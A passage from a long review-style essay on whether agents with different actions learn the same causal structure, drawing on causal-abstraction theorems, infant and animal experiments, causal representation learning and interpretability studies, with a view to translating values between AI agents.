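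The lamp with two hidden bits shows a subtler problem. Ada and Ben each look at it in the morning and in the evening. Ada sees the bit $p$ both times, and Ben, who sees the lamp only while he presses the button, sees $p \oplus q$ both times. They give identical probabilities to "what the lamp shows", with probability 1/2 each for lit both times and dark both times. All the conditions seem to hold, and a translator would match Ada's "lit" with Ben's "lit". But the match would be right only half the time, because $p$ and $p \oplus q$ are independent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since Ada and Ben have observed different things under the same name. Their probabilities couldn't have revealed this, so someone has to know that the button was up for Ada and down for Ben.

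The agents must also agree on how to divide the observations into parts. Wentworth and Lorell assume that they can, and note that the parts are typically separate in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require it. The division affects which latents are natural. Suppose one part contains the speeds of all the molecules in a gas and the other their directions of motion. The speeds determine the temperature, but the directions give no information about it, so temperature is no longer redundant. Since the two parts are independent, the only natural latent is a constant.

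The agreed division of the world by place has some basis in physics, however, at least for agents that get their information locally. The sensors of any physical agent occupy a particular region, and the forces that Milburn and Shrapnel discuss make well-separated things nearly independent of each other. The requirement that agents observe the same things has less of a physical basis, because whether they meet it depends on what each agent does.

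### Agents that cope with change

Agents that have never been in contact may still have to agree if they are all successful. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision, perhaps after seeing some features of its environment, and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. The environment then changes, and the agent learns what has changed but gets no chance to practise. The changes are local interventions, which transform a variable's value without reference to the other variables, for example by fixing or shifting it, and random mixtures of these interventions. The agent's regret is the difference between the best possible expected utility and its own.

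"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that if an agent's decisions are optimal under a large set of distributional shifts, then in almost all environments someone who knows those decisions and the utility function can recover the causal graph and probabilities for every variable that influences the utility. If the agent has a small regret, they can recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, though some weak causal links may be missing. The result doesn't depend on the agent's internal workings or training. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to choose decisions with low regret.

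The proof works by finding the point at which the best decision flips, as Ashton's weather example can illustrate. An agent gets one unit for wearing a coat in the rain or going without one in the sun, and has to choose without looking outside. With probability $r$ a machine holds the air pressure high, which brings sun with probability 0.9, and otherwise another machine makes it rain. The agent should leave the coat at home when $0.9r > 0.5$, or $r > 0.56$. An observer who sees only whether the agent wears the coat can therefore find the flipping point and work out that high pressure brings sun with probability $0.5/0.56$, or about 0.9. If the first machine holds the barometer needle high instead, the probability of sun is $0.5r$, and the agent should never go out without the coat. The observer can thus tell from the agent's choices that pressure influences the weather and the needle doesn't.

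Predictive states merge the flat with the working dial and the flat with the dummy dial. A robust agent can't, because it has to forecast the temperature after someone forces the dial to 16, and the correct forecast differs between the two flats. The theorem also implies that if two agents disagree about the causal links between the same variables, at least one of them must do badly under some change, which a designer can look for.

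The theorem may seem circular, because doing well under every intervention seems close to already knowing what every intervention does. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) themselves warn in *General agents contain world models* that assuming competence under interventions amounts to assuming a causal model. The theorem still adds something, because it starts from a single decision about a single utility and recovers the relations among hidden variables that the agent may never have observed.

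### What the convergence depends on

Richens and Everitt's theorem also uses a list of interventions. In the exact transformations, the list could contain whatever an agent was able to do, but here it contains changes that might happen to the agent's environment, whoever or whatever causes them. An agent with no hands could satisfy the theorem's conditions if it forecast well after floods, repairs and other people's interference. The resulting causal structure therefore depends much less on what the agent can do. But the theorem covers only agents that are robust to these changes, and Ben, who has only ever seen the lamp with the button down, has had no reason to become robust to its release.

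Richens and Everitt also assume that the environment consists of a given set of variables that includes all their common causes, and they say that their interventions do not naturally represent changes to that set. As Eberhardt's rewritten variables showed, what counts as changing one variable at a time depends on which variables one starts with, so a different set would give a different list of such changes.

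Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only what affects the agent's utility. An agent that is robust at predicting temperature doesn't need to learn how hospital consent forms work. If such a forecaster succeeds an agent whose values concern consent, its competence at forecasting won't ensure that its model can represent those values. The proofs also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect its utility by changing the environment. A classifier satisfies this assumption, but a tenant who turns up her own heating doesn't. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title claims that extension.

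The sequel does let the agent act on its environment. Richens and colleagues replace changes in the environment with changes in the goal. The environment has finitely many states, all of which the agent observes, and it can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals, or choices between such sequences, and for each goal it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent. If $P$ is the true probability that an action taken in one state leads to another, one can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ from the agent's choices alone, with

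$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 1/2 and goals of 201 steps, an optimal agent reveals the probability to within 0.05, and one that succeeds only half as often still reveals it to within about 0.07.

The method is to offer the agent a bet. It must return to a state and take a certain action 100 times, and it can aim for a particular outcome to occur either at most $r$ times or more than $r$ times. If the outcome has a probability of 0.3, a perfect agent switches from the second aim to the first when $r$ reaches about 30. Richens and colleagues also tried a version of this on agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the average error still shrank as they learned to handle longer goals. No such method works on an agent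 that cares only about the next step, because its choices can be perfect without revealing anything about the probabilities.

Halpern and Piermont's theorem recovers an agent's beliefs, whereas this one recovers facts about the actual environment, because it assumes that the agent succeeds there. Two successful agents with the same actions must therefore agree. But the facts recovered are the results of each agent's own actions, so two general agents with different actions would yield different tables, both correct. The theorem doesn't cover the corridor agent whose only command returns it to the left end, since that agent has one action and can't reach most of the corridor. According to its title, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything, which would bring it closer to covering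 Ada and Ben's situation.

Even agents with the same actions may disagree about the direction of causation. Richens and colleagues note that if a state consists of two variables recorded at the same time, almost any table of transition probabilities is consistent with a causal arrow in either direction between them. An agent can pursue any goal perfectly without knowing which direction is right, so adapting to new goals takes less causal knowledge than adapting to changes in the environment. Values about reaching states can be translated between such agents, but values about which of two simultaneous variables controls the other may not be translatable.

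### What the world settles and what the agents must share

| Result | What the agents come to agree on | Supplied by the world | Shared beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubenstein and colleagues | Expected utility of each listed intervention | Whether different ways of making the same coarse change have the same coarse effects | The list and the coarse variables |
| Beckers and Halpern, strong abstraction | Expected utility of every coarse intervention | The same | The detailed and the coarse variables |
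| Wentworth and Lorell | A latent variable | Whether two parts of the world both reveal whatever connects them | What counts as the same observation, and how to divide observations into parts |
| Richens and Everitt | The causal graph of whatever affects utility | The graph, and the changes that happen | The variables, and what the utility depends on |
| Richens and colleagues | The results of each action | Those results | The states and the actions |

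These results do most to weaken the claim that causal direction depends on the agent. If two agents have the same sufficiently detailed variables and face the same wide range of changes, they can't draw an arrow in opposite directions and both do well, whatever their powers or purposes. This applies to the clinics and the caretakers, who disagreed because their variables were too coarse. The theorems don't cover Price's time-reversed agents, because they all assume which way an intervention's effects run.

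Grain is harder to settle, because every theorem starts from variables, states or observations that someone has already chosen. Wentworth and Lorell come closest to deriving variables from the world itself, but they must start with a division into parts. A designer can reduce the dependence on any one agent by expanding the list of interventions to include everything that any of the agents can do, and then everything that might happen to the system. Each addition lets the translation serve more agents, but it also rules out more of the coarse models, as the third diet ruled out total cholesterol. With a long enough list, the only exact model left may be the detailed one, which is too large for any of the agents to use.

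## Experiments on how people and animals learn causes by acting

The theorems describe agents that already cope with many changes or many goals, but real learners start with much less. Menzies and Price answered the circularity objection by saying that everyone learns what "bringing about" means by doing it, from an early age, and that agents then reason by analogy to causes they can't control. Psychologists have tested ideas close to both claims. The first claim looks too strong if it means that learners must act before they can recognise a cause. The second seems to hold for humans by about the age of four, though analogy with their own actions is only part of the reason.

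### Infants in sticky mittens

Three-month-old babies can't yet reach for a toy and grip it. In *Action experience alters 3-month-old infants' perception of others' actions* (2005), Sommerville, Woodward and Needham gave 30 of them Velcro mittens and toys that stuck to the mittens, so that a baby could pick up a toy by swiping at it. (This is the psychologist Amanda Woodward, not the philosopher James Woodward.) Each infant had 200 seconds with the toys, half of them before watching an adult reach for similar toys and half afterwards.

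Infants tend to look longer at things that are new to them. An actor in a similar mitten reached repeatedly for one of two toys until the infant's looking time had halved. The experimenters then swapped the toys, and the actor reached sometimes to the old place for a different toy and sometimes to a new place for the same toy. Of the 15 infants who had already used the mittens, 11 looked longer when she reached for a different toy, compared with 4 of the 15 who hadn't. Among the infants who had used the mittens, the effect correlated with how much time they had spent touching a toy while looking at it (0.57), but not reliably with how long they had looked at the toys (0.18).

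The infants who used the mittens first had also seen the mittens pick things up, so perhaps watching would have been enough. Gerson and Woodward, in *Learning from their own actions*, compared 30 infants who acted with 30 who only watched, and found an effect unique to acting. Van den Berg and Gredebäck (2020), in *The sticky mittens paradigm*, reviewed later studies and counted six independent samples in which training changed how infants saw other people's actions. They found much weaker evidence that training improves the infants' own reaching, which is odd because it was supposed to work by improving reaching.

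These experiments measure whether infants notice what someone is reaching for, not whether they understand causes. Sommerville and colleagues suggest that the infants may have learned that mittens move toys, but they didn't test this. The review describes a study by Rakison and Krogh that tested causal understanding more directly. Infants of four and a half months played with sticky or ordinary mittens, then watched one ball run into another. Only the infants who had used sticky mittens detected the causal relation, and they didn't carry this ability over to new situations.

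### Seeing a collision as causal

Infants also come to see causes in collisions without training. Albert Michotte first studied this kind of perception in adults in the 1940s. *Michotte's research on perceptual impressions of causality*, a registered replication study, describes his display, in which a black square moves until it touches a red square, then stops, and the red square immediately moves off at the same speed. People report seeing the black square push the red one, although the display shows only moving shapes.

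According to *A comparative study of causal perception in Guinea baboons*, the impression that one shape made another move disappears if there is a pause before the second shape moves or a space between the two. Newborns already pay more attention to the continuous motion of a direct collision. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* puts causal perception at six months, which is also about when infants start to reach well, so the timing doesn't show whether acting produces it.

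Better evidence comes from infants who can't reach. Liu et al. (2019) showed 152 of them, across five experiments, a person reaching for an object by a short or a roundabout path. If the hand changed the object's state on contact, the infants looked longer at the roundabout reach, as though they had expected the short one. At three months, this difference disappeared when a small gap in space and time separated the action from its effect. These infants had no mittens, but Van den Berg and Gredebäck report that a pooled analysis of these and earlier experiments found larger effects in infants who had trained with them, so acting seems to strengthen a sensitivity that exists without it.

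Menzies and Price could reply that an infant who can't reach is still an agent, since babies cry and get fed. Van den Berg and Gredebäck cite evidence that fetuses already tend to make goal-directed hand movements at 22 weeks. Nobody can recruit a human who has never acted, so no experiment on infants can show what Dummett's intelligent trees would think. But the infants in Liu's experiments responded to a kind of causal connection they had not been able to produce by reaching, so people probably don't learn about each kind of cause by first bringing it about.

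### Toddlers who predict but don't act

Someone can see a collision as causal without seeing any use for it. In 1997 Michael Tomasello and Josep Call imagined an ape that sees the wind shake a branch until the fruit falls. They thought most primatologists would be astounded if the ape itself then shook the branch. *Just do it?* (2009), by Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues including the philosopher James Woodward, reports an experiment that tested a similar case with children. A block slid along a track, apparently by itself, and touched a base. A toy plane wired to the base then lit up and spun. A hidden helper controlled both the block and the plane.

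After four rounds, the block touched the base and nothing happened. Sixteen of 18 toddlers, who averaged two years old, looked over at the plane, as did 16 of 18 preschoolers, who averaged nearly four. Both groups had learned to expect the plane to start. The experimenter then handed over the block and asked the child to make the toy go. Ten of the 16 preschoolers who had passed the first test pushed the block to the base without prompting. None of the 16 toddlers did so in a minute of play. After the experimenter moved the block almost all the way as a hint, 14 toddlers completed the action, but none of them looked to see whether the plane would start.

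That look was the main measure of success, and the team repeated the test with changes to what the children saw or heard first.

| Children | What they saw or heard first | Looked at the plane after moving the block |
|---|---|---|
| Preschoolers | Block moves by itself | 14 of 16 |
| Toddlers | Block moves by itself | 0 of 14 |
| Toddlers | The same, with no failed round | 1 of 14 |
| Toddlers | An adult's hand moves the block | 13 of 16 |
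| Toddlers | Block moves by itself, then once with an adult's hand | 9 of 16 |
| Toddlers | Block moves by itself, plane fixed directly to the base | 11 of 16 |
| Toddlers | Block moves by itself, adult says it "can make it go" | 8 of 16 |
| Toddlers | The same, with different words in the request to act | 10 of 16 |
| Toddlers | Block moves by itself, adult only draws attention to it | 1 of 16 |

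The groups are small, and Bonawitz and colleagues warn that they ran each experiment separately, without randomly assigning children across them. So the difference between 8 and 11 means little, but the difference between 0 or 1 and 8 or more is hard to attribute to chance. The toddlers were willing to use the block, since they all did so repeatedly when the experimenters showed them afterwards that it worked.

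These results partly fit Menzies and Price's agency theory. Seeing someone act helped the toddlers a great deal. Of 18 who had learned the sequence from an adult's hand, 15 expected the plane to start when the block later moved alone, so they could already extend an expectation from what agents do to what happens without them. But fixing the plane to the base helped about as much, with no agent involved, and so did one sentence from an adult. Two-year-olds therefore have most of what Woodward called an agent causal viewpoint, and also a fully causal one that at first covers little more than things that touch.

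Two follow-ups support this reading. In *Mind the Gap*, Muentener, Bonawitz and colleagues (2012) measured looking times instead of actions. They found that whether the objects touched mattered to toddlers only if an agent might have been present or an adult used causal language. In *Giving the Giggles*, Muentener, Friel and Schulz (2012) found that toddlers again failed to act when the outcome was physical. When the outcome was psychological, the toddlers did move from predicting it to trying to produce it, so they had no general difficulty with that step.

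How much we can conclude from these failures depends on the test. Waismeyer et al. (2015) say that designing a new action has been proposed as a "gold-standard" test of whether a learner has inferred a cause. This test is demanding, but using it alone would favour the agency theory from the start, because a child who understood the causal connection but didn't think of using it would be counted as not understanding it.

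### Adults who have only watched

Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005), in *Seeing Versus Doing*, tested people on a problem almost identical to Ashton's barometer. They gave 48 students records of 20 chimpanzees, listing whether each had raised levels of three invented substances. They told half the students that pixin causes both sonin and xanthan. This matches the barometer case, where air pressure causes both the reading and the weather. They told the other half that sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan. Both groups saw the same records, and each causal link held with probability 0.9.

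The students then estimated how many of 20 new chimpanzees would have raised xanthan. In one question a doctor found raised sonin in all of them, and in another the doctor gave them a substance that raised it. If pixin is the common cause, the chance of raised xanthan is 0.82 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. These figures match the chances of sun after a high reading and after pressing the barometer's button.

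| What the students had been told | Doctor finds raised sonin | Doctor raises sonin |
|---|---|---|
| Pixin causes both | 14.8 (correct: 16) | 9.0 (correct: 10) |
| Sonin causes pixin, which causes xanthan | 13.7 (correct: 16) | 14.0 (correct: 16) |

The students had not seen anyone intervene on these chimpanzees, and nothing in the records indicated that half of any group with raised sonin would have raised xanthan. They inferred the effects of intervening from what they had observed. In another of the four experiments, with 32 students, the records showed a bacterium as either common or rare in dogs. The students' predictions about an intervention on one of the bacterium's effects changed accordingly, so they were using the data as well as the diagram.

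Participants were less accurate about prevention. When the doctor lowered sonin, the common-cause group predicted on average that 6.3 animals would have raised xanthan, although the correct answer was still 10. Individual answers also varied widely, with a standard deviation of nearly six animals around the average of 9.0.

The students were told which substances caused which, so the experiment shows how adults use a causal model, not how they first acquire one. Acting does seem to help people acquire one. Waldmann and Hagmayer cite earlier work in which people who had to discover the structure did somewhat better when they could intervene, though still far from perfectly. The advantage may not extend to every skill. *Seeing is as good as doing* concluded that people learned to control a complex changing system as well by watching as by acting.

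### Rats and the lever

*Causal Reasoning in Rats* (Blaisdell, Sawa and Waldmann, 2006) reported a similar distinction in rats, using 32 of them in the first experiment. The rats first learned by observation that a light was paired with a tone and also with food. The experimenters then added a lever that produced the tone when some of the rats pressed it, while the other rats heard the same pattern of tones regardless of what they did. Rats that only heard the tone expected food, but rats that produced it themselves did not. This is the right inference if the light causes both the tone and the food, because a tone the rat produced is not evidence that the light occurred.

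Bonawitz and colleagues point to critiques of this interpretation by Penn and Povinelli (2007) and by Dwyer, Starns and Honey (2009). One worry is that a rat's expectations show only in its behaviour, and a rat that has just pressed a lever is standing at the lever, so it may expect food without looking for it. The interpretation also depends on an assumption by Blaisdell's team, described in *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems*, that rats represent an earlier stimulus as the cause of a later one. Bowers and Timberlake (2018) object that the team treated the lever press no differently from any other possible cause. If a second light would have explained the tone just as well, the result concerns rival causes in general rather than acting in particular. Leising, Wong and colleagues defend the causal account in *The special status of actions in causal reasoning in rats* and, as the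 title indicates, think that actions are different from other causes.

Taken at face value, the result counts against the claim that learners need to act first, since the rats learned the structure by watching and applied it to a lever they had not used in training. But it doesn't show that an ape that saw the wind shake fruit from a branch would think to shake the branch itself. Bonawitz and colleagues knew of no study in which animals that had only watched a sequence then devised a suitable new intervention, and one study suggested that dogs don't do this.

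### Where a concept comes from and what it is about

How people acquire a concept doesn't show whether it is relative to them, as "heavy" is and "weighs ten kilograms" is not. Woodward could accept that infants see causes only after they have pushed something, and Price could accept that newborns see causes, because they disagree about what makes causal judgements true, not about when people start making them. Waldmann and Hagmayer had to take a position on what makes causal judgements true to mark the answers in their experiment. They count 10 as correct because, in the model they described, sonin has no influence on xanthan, whoever raises the sonin.

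Of these experiments, the mittens study comes closest to comparing learners with different powers. For a few minutes, the mittens gave one group of infants more actions they could take, and that group distinguished two events that the other group treated alike. This difference in grain is temporary, because infants without training come to make the same distinction at five or six months, once they can reach.

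Every participant in these experiments had hands, remembered the past and grew up among people. The toddlers and preschoolers were visitors to a science museum, most of them white and middle class, and the adults were students at one German university. Similar answers from such people are good evidence that a value about control can pass from one of them to another, but weak evidence about agents with other bodies.

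The causal models behind an individual's values can also be wrong. A designer who copied the students' beliefs would copy their mistake about lowering sonin. It would be safer to use people's answers to identify which relation they care about, and experiments to find the facts about that relation.

The effect of language is the most encouraging result for translation between humans. Two-year-olds who heard an adult say that a block could make a toy plane go were much more likely to expect the plane to start when they pushed the block themselves than those who saw the same events without hearing this. People can therefore learn causal distinctions that their own actions never revealed, which helps explain how someone who has never operated on a heart can share a surgeon's model of what an operation would do. But the children who heard the sentence could see the same block and plane as the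 adult and already understood "make it go".

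## Experiments on whether artificial learners find the same causal structure

Psychologists can change what a baby can do by giving it sticky mittens, but they can't raise two groups of children with different bodies and compare the causes each group finds. Engineers can come closer to this with artificial learners because they control what each learner sees and does, and can inspect it afterwards. But most of their experiments vary something other than the learner's actions, such as its starting weights, design or amount of training.

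### Recovering variables from images

To find useful causal structure in an image of a teapot, a learner must first work out that the scene contains an object with a position, a rotation and a colour, because single pixels are not useful causal variables. This task is called causal representation learning. According to Brehmer, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, it is impossible from observation alone. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a learner can do it from pairs of images that show a scene before and after random interventions, even without being told what the interventions were.

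A ball moving in two dimensions shows why observation isn't enough. If its horizontal and vertical positions are normally distributed with the same spread, any two perpendicular axes describe its movements equally well, just as the midpoint and the gap described Spirtes's two particles as well as their positions did. Interventions that sometimes move the ball only horizontally or only vertically would identify those axes. *CITRIS* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2022) proves that if interventions always change two variables together, or never change either, there are systems in which no learner can separate the two.

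Their own learner gets a video and, for each step, a list of the variables that someone has intervened on, though not their new values. The list helps a great deal, because it tells the learner how many variables there are and when each was disturbed. But even when the learning goes perfectly, how finely it divides the scene into variables depends on the available interventions. Suppose a ball rolls around inside one of two boxes, and only an intervention can move it to the other box, where it lands in the same relative place. The learner recovers "which box" as a causal variable and puts the ball's place within the box into a leftover group, for everything that interventions don't affect. If the intervention also shifted the ball within the box, the learner would recover the ball's whole position as one variable.

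The method works well on simulated scenes. Lippe and colleagues tested it on videos of a teapot with changing position, rotation, colour and lighting. The learned variables matched the right factors at 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and their strongest match with any wrong factor averaged 0.01. A rival method that assumes the factors are independent got 0.65 and 0.20. In another test, based on the video game Pong, nobody intervened on the game score, so by design it belonged in the leftover group. A player would value the score most, but a translation that carried over only the causal variables would lose it.

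### Variables that follow the controls

A year later, *BISCUIT* (Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues, 2023) removed the list. The learner sees the images and the agent's actions, such as the movements of a robot arm, and has to work out which variables each action affects. Lippe and colleagues assume that each variable has only two ways of behaving, one when the agent interacts with it and one when the agent doesn't. They prove that if no two variables respond to the actions in the same pattern, and the effects vary enough, any two models that fit the data perfectly have the same variables, up to their order and the scale of each. For eight variables, five different actions can be enough.

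This theorem implies that learners with the same actions agree, but that learners with different actions can disagree, as in the example of Spirtes's particles. Suppose the particles drift a little at random. One agent can push either particle two units to the right. Another can slide both particles two units to the right, or widen the gap between them by two units. The table gives the average shift that each action produces.

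| Action | First particle | Second particle | Midpoint | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Agent that pushes:* push the first | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| *Agent that pushes:* push the second | 0 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| *Agent that slides and widens:* slide both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| *Agent that slides and widens:* widen the gap | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |

For the agent that pushes, each particle's position can shift by 0 or 2, but the gap has three possible shifts, so it can't be one of that agent's variables. For the agent that slides and widens, the midpoint and the gap each have two possible shifts, but each particle's position has three. If the theorem's other conditions hold, the agents will therefore learn different variables from the same particles, and both will be right. Janzing and Garrido Mejia's elementary actions would lead to the same difference in variables.

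As before, the disagreement does not harm values about where the particles are. Both of Lippe's methods rule out the more serious kind of loss by assuming that different states of the scene always produce different images. No variable can therefore be hidden the way the second bit was when Ada looked at the lamp. The methods show how learners with different actions divide up what they can all see, but they don't cover cases in which acting reveals something new.

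### The same data and different answers

In practice, learners may disagree even when their data and interventions are identical. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, built a test from a tunnel with a coloured light at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarisers (filters that block some of the light, depending on their angle) in between. The five causes to find were the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. The experimenters set all five, so they knew the right answers. To check that the images contained enough information, they trained a network with the right answers, and it could recover all five from new images.

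Gamella and colleagues tried a method from each of three families, including the one to which CITRIS belongs, and none recovered the causes consistently. One method looks for interventions in a collection of 60,000 images. Its variables had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ones on images from a simple simulator of the tunnel, but 0.29 on real images. When they ran it five times with different random starting weights, it returned very different causal graphs each time. On average, a graph differed from the true one in 7.6 places, though there are only ten pairs of variables.

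The experimenters suspect that noise caused the failure, since the light flickers and real sensors make errors, while the method assumes that each setting produces exactly one image. Their test doesn't show whether the assumptions about causal graphs are realistic, because they imposed the graph themselves. For comparing learners, the disagreement among the five runs matters more than the cause of the failure. If five copies of one learner disagree this much, a difference between two learners with different actions proves little until someone has measured how much learners with the same actions differ.

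### Maps that can find anything

Two learners that look different may still have the same causal structure in different coordinates. To check, researchers look for a map from one to the other that respects interventions, as Beckers and Halpern's definitions require. In neural network research, this usually means testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, examined this method on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". An algorithm could do this with one inner variable that records whether the names come in the same order both times. To test whether a network uses this variable, a researcher runs the network on two sentences and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other.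 The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network then gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

The part to copy can be a set of coordinates in a new representation of the internal state, rather than a particular set of neurons. An alignment map rewrites the state in these coordinates, the researcher swaps some of them, and the inverse map turns the result back into a state of the network. Most researchers use linear maps, which can rotate the coordinates but not bend them, although the definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity.

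Sutter and colleagues prove that without such a limit, any network that meets five conditions can be matched with any algorithm for the same task:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can;
- the network's internal state at every layer still identifies the input exactly;
- at every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
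- the network solves the task.

Roughly, the reason is that the internal state identifies the sentence, so the map itself can calculate the value of the algorithm's inner variable and store it in separate coordinates. A swap then usually produces a combination of coordinates that no real sentence produces, so the inverse map can send that combination to whichever internal state leads to the required answer.

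The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data, or that it would work on new sentences. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and tested them on sentences held back from training. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy in aligning the algorithm with models that had random weights, although these models can't do the task. The two smallest models didn't learn the task even when fully trained, but the algorithm could still be aligned with them, less accurately than before training.

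Even flexible maps failed to match one candidate algorithm in a simpler task, where a small network had to judge whether two pairs of inputs were alike in the same way. The algorithm began by copying its first input, and no map scored much above 50% for it, probably because the maps were too small. Linear maps did distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. For the largest Pythia model, they came close to a perfect match only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

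The result matters for value translation because an alignment map plays the same role as de Blanc's $\phi$. Suppose a designer searches a new agent's network for the variable that records whether a tenant controls her heating. With a flexible enough map, the designer may find it even in a network that has learned nothing about heating, because the map supplies the variable. The translated utility function would then pass every test of this kind, even though it refers to something the agent doesn't represent.

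Limiting the map prevents this, but someone has to choose the limit. Linear maps are the right choice if networks store information linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks don't always do so. They see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, a problem they call the non-linear representation dilemma. Two designers who set different limits could therefore find different variables in the same network. A translation could thus depend on who makes it, even if causal structure does not.

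### One dictionary for four language models

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler maps to compare four language models of between one and two billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. It used sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature might respond to the word "free" or to religious topics. Researchers normally build a separate dictionary for each model, and features from separate dictionaries match only partly.

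Ognev and colleagues built one dictionary of about 33,000 features for all four models. The models processed the same passages. Each had its own encoder, which turned its internal state into features, and its own decoder, which turned features back into an internal state. For each passage, the method selected 128 features using all four models together. Half the time during training, it used only one randomly chosen model to select them, so that each model would later work without the others. Training also rewarded each model's features for reconstructing the other models' states.

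The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' states as separate dictionaries did. To check that features meant the same thing across models, the team labelled 90 of them separately from each model's examples, and for 88 features all four labels gave the same concept. Since the encoders are nearly linear, the maps were much less able to produce a false match than the flexible ones that Sutter and colleagues tried. But the training rewarded agreement, and Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that it directly optimised two of their three measures of sharing. Models added later provide better evidence. The team froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for each added model, and the results were nearly as good as when that model had its own dictionary.

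A feature that responds to the same passages in two models may still have different effects in each. To test this, the team steered the models by adding a feature to a model's internal state as it wrote, then checked whether the text moved towards the feature's concept. They did this with 12 features in each of the four models, and language models judged the results without being told which texts had been steered.

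| Strength of steering | Rise in share of texts showing the concept | Effect on the writing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.22 | Coherence almost unchanged |
| 2 | 0.30 to 0.42 | Visibly less coherent |
| 4 | About 0.5 | Fluency collapsed |

Adding a random feature of the same size changed the share by at most 0.04, so the effect came from the particular feature. Features for geological strata and for writing in capital letters steered all four models, and features for religion, war reporting and nutrition each steered three. Features that detect month names or the years in citations steered none, so a feature can respond to a word without making the model produce it.

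Agreement was also partial on other measures. The team listed the 30 words each feature made more likely in each model, and two models' lists typically overlapped by 0.19, compared with 0 for mismatched features. This understates the agreement, since the geology feature promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. Scores for how strongly each feature affects a model's output had a correlation of only 0.48 between models. Ognev and colleagues conclude that their results "do not establish latent-level causal equivalence" (a latent is a feature). A designer could use the dictionary to find where a new model represents tenants, but would still have to check what the model does with that representation.

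### What agreement on human text can show

The team repeated some measurements on Wikipedia, which they hadn't used to build the dictionary, and the features were still shared. They infer that sharing is a property of the models and not of the text. That is fair with respect to the dictionary's training text, but the models themselves had already learned from large amounts of human writing, and testing them on different passages doesn't undo that.

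Human writers had already divided the world into tenants, dials and rooms. If four models trained on their writing all have a feature for tenants, the agreement might come from the world, from the writers, or from both. The models had also all learned the same single action, predicting the next piece of text. The experiment varied the models' designs but kept their actions and the writers they learned from roughly constant.

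This agreement still helps anyone who wants to carry human values from one language model to another, because those values concern the categories that people write about, and different designs apparently preserve many of those categories. But the agreement can't show that a learner without human teachers, or agents with different powers, would arrive at the same categories.

### Doing well with an inaccurate model

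Agents that learn by acting provide a different kind of evidence. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent must model its actions accurately to succeed at goals that take many steps, but the part of the agent that its designers call a world model needn't be accurate.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested this on three well-known designs, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM. Each turns observations into an internal code and predicts how the code will change after each action. Let $r(s)$ be the code for state $s$, $f(s,a)$ the state that really follows when the agent takes action $a$, and $\hat f$ the agent's prediction. They call a world model faithful if

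$$\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a)) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a,$$

and if different states always have different codes. In a faithful model, predicting with the code gives the same result as waiting to see what happens and then encoding it.

None of the designs was faithful, even on tasks as simple as swinging up a pole on a moving cart. In the table, the score is the reward the agent earned on the cart task, and consistency is how well it predicted its own codes 30 steps ahead, with 100% as perfect. A high value on one doesn't guarantee a high value on the other.

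| Design and input | Score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, exact positions and speeds | 878 | 83.4% |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus speeds | 865 | 5.0% |
| LeWM, exact positions and speeds | 757 | 99.9% |
| LeWM, one image plus speeds | 195 | 94.4% |

TD-MPC2 did almost as well with a world model whose predictions were nearly useless 30 steps ahead. It may have stored the information it needed in the parts that choose actions. LeWM's predictions were good in both cases, but 30 steps is too short for planning the whole swing, and its score fell by three quarters. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples from small, deterministic tasks, and don't claim that every such design fails. The results still mean that comparing two agents' scores doesn't show whether their world models agree, and that comparing their world models may miss information stored elsewhere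 in the agents.

Two faithful models of the same states, with codes $r_1$ and $r_2$, must also be relabellings of each other, whatever actions their agents have. A utility function $U_1$ on the codes of the first therefore translates without loss into $U_2(z) = U_1(r_1(r_2^{-1}(z)))$ on the codes of the second. This works because faithfulness requires a different code for every state, including states that an agent could never distinguish through its own actions and senses. Ben could not build a faithful model of the lamp, since he has no way to see the first bit.

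### A test with different actions

A direct test would put two learners with different actions in the same environment, with no human text or labels in common, and then try to translate a utility function from one to the other. The light tunnel would suit this well because it is a physical system whose causes are known. One learner could turn each polariser separately, while the other could only turn both together by the same angle. Both could change the colours of the light.

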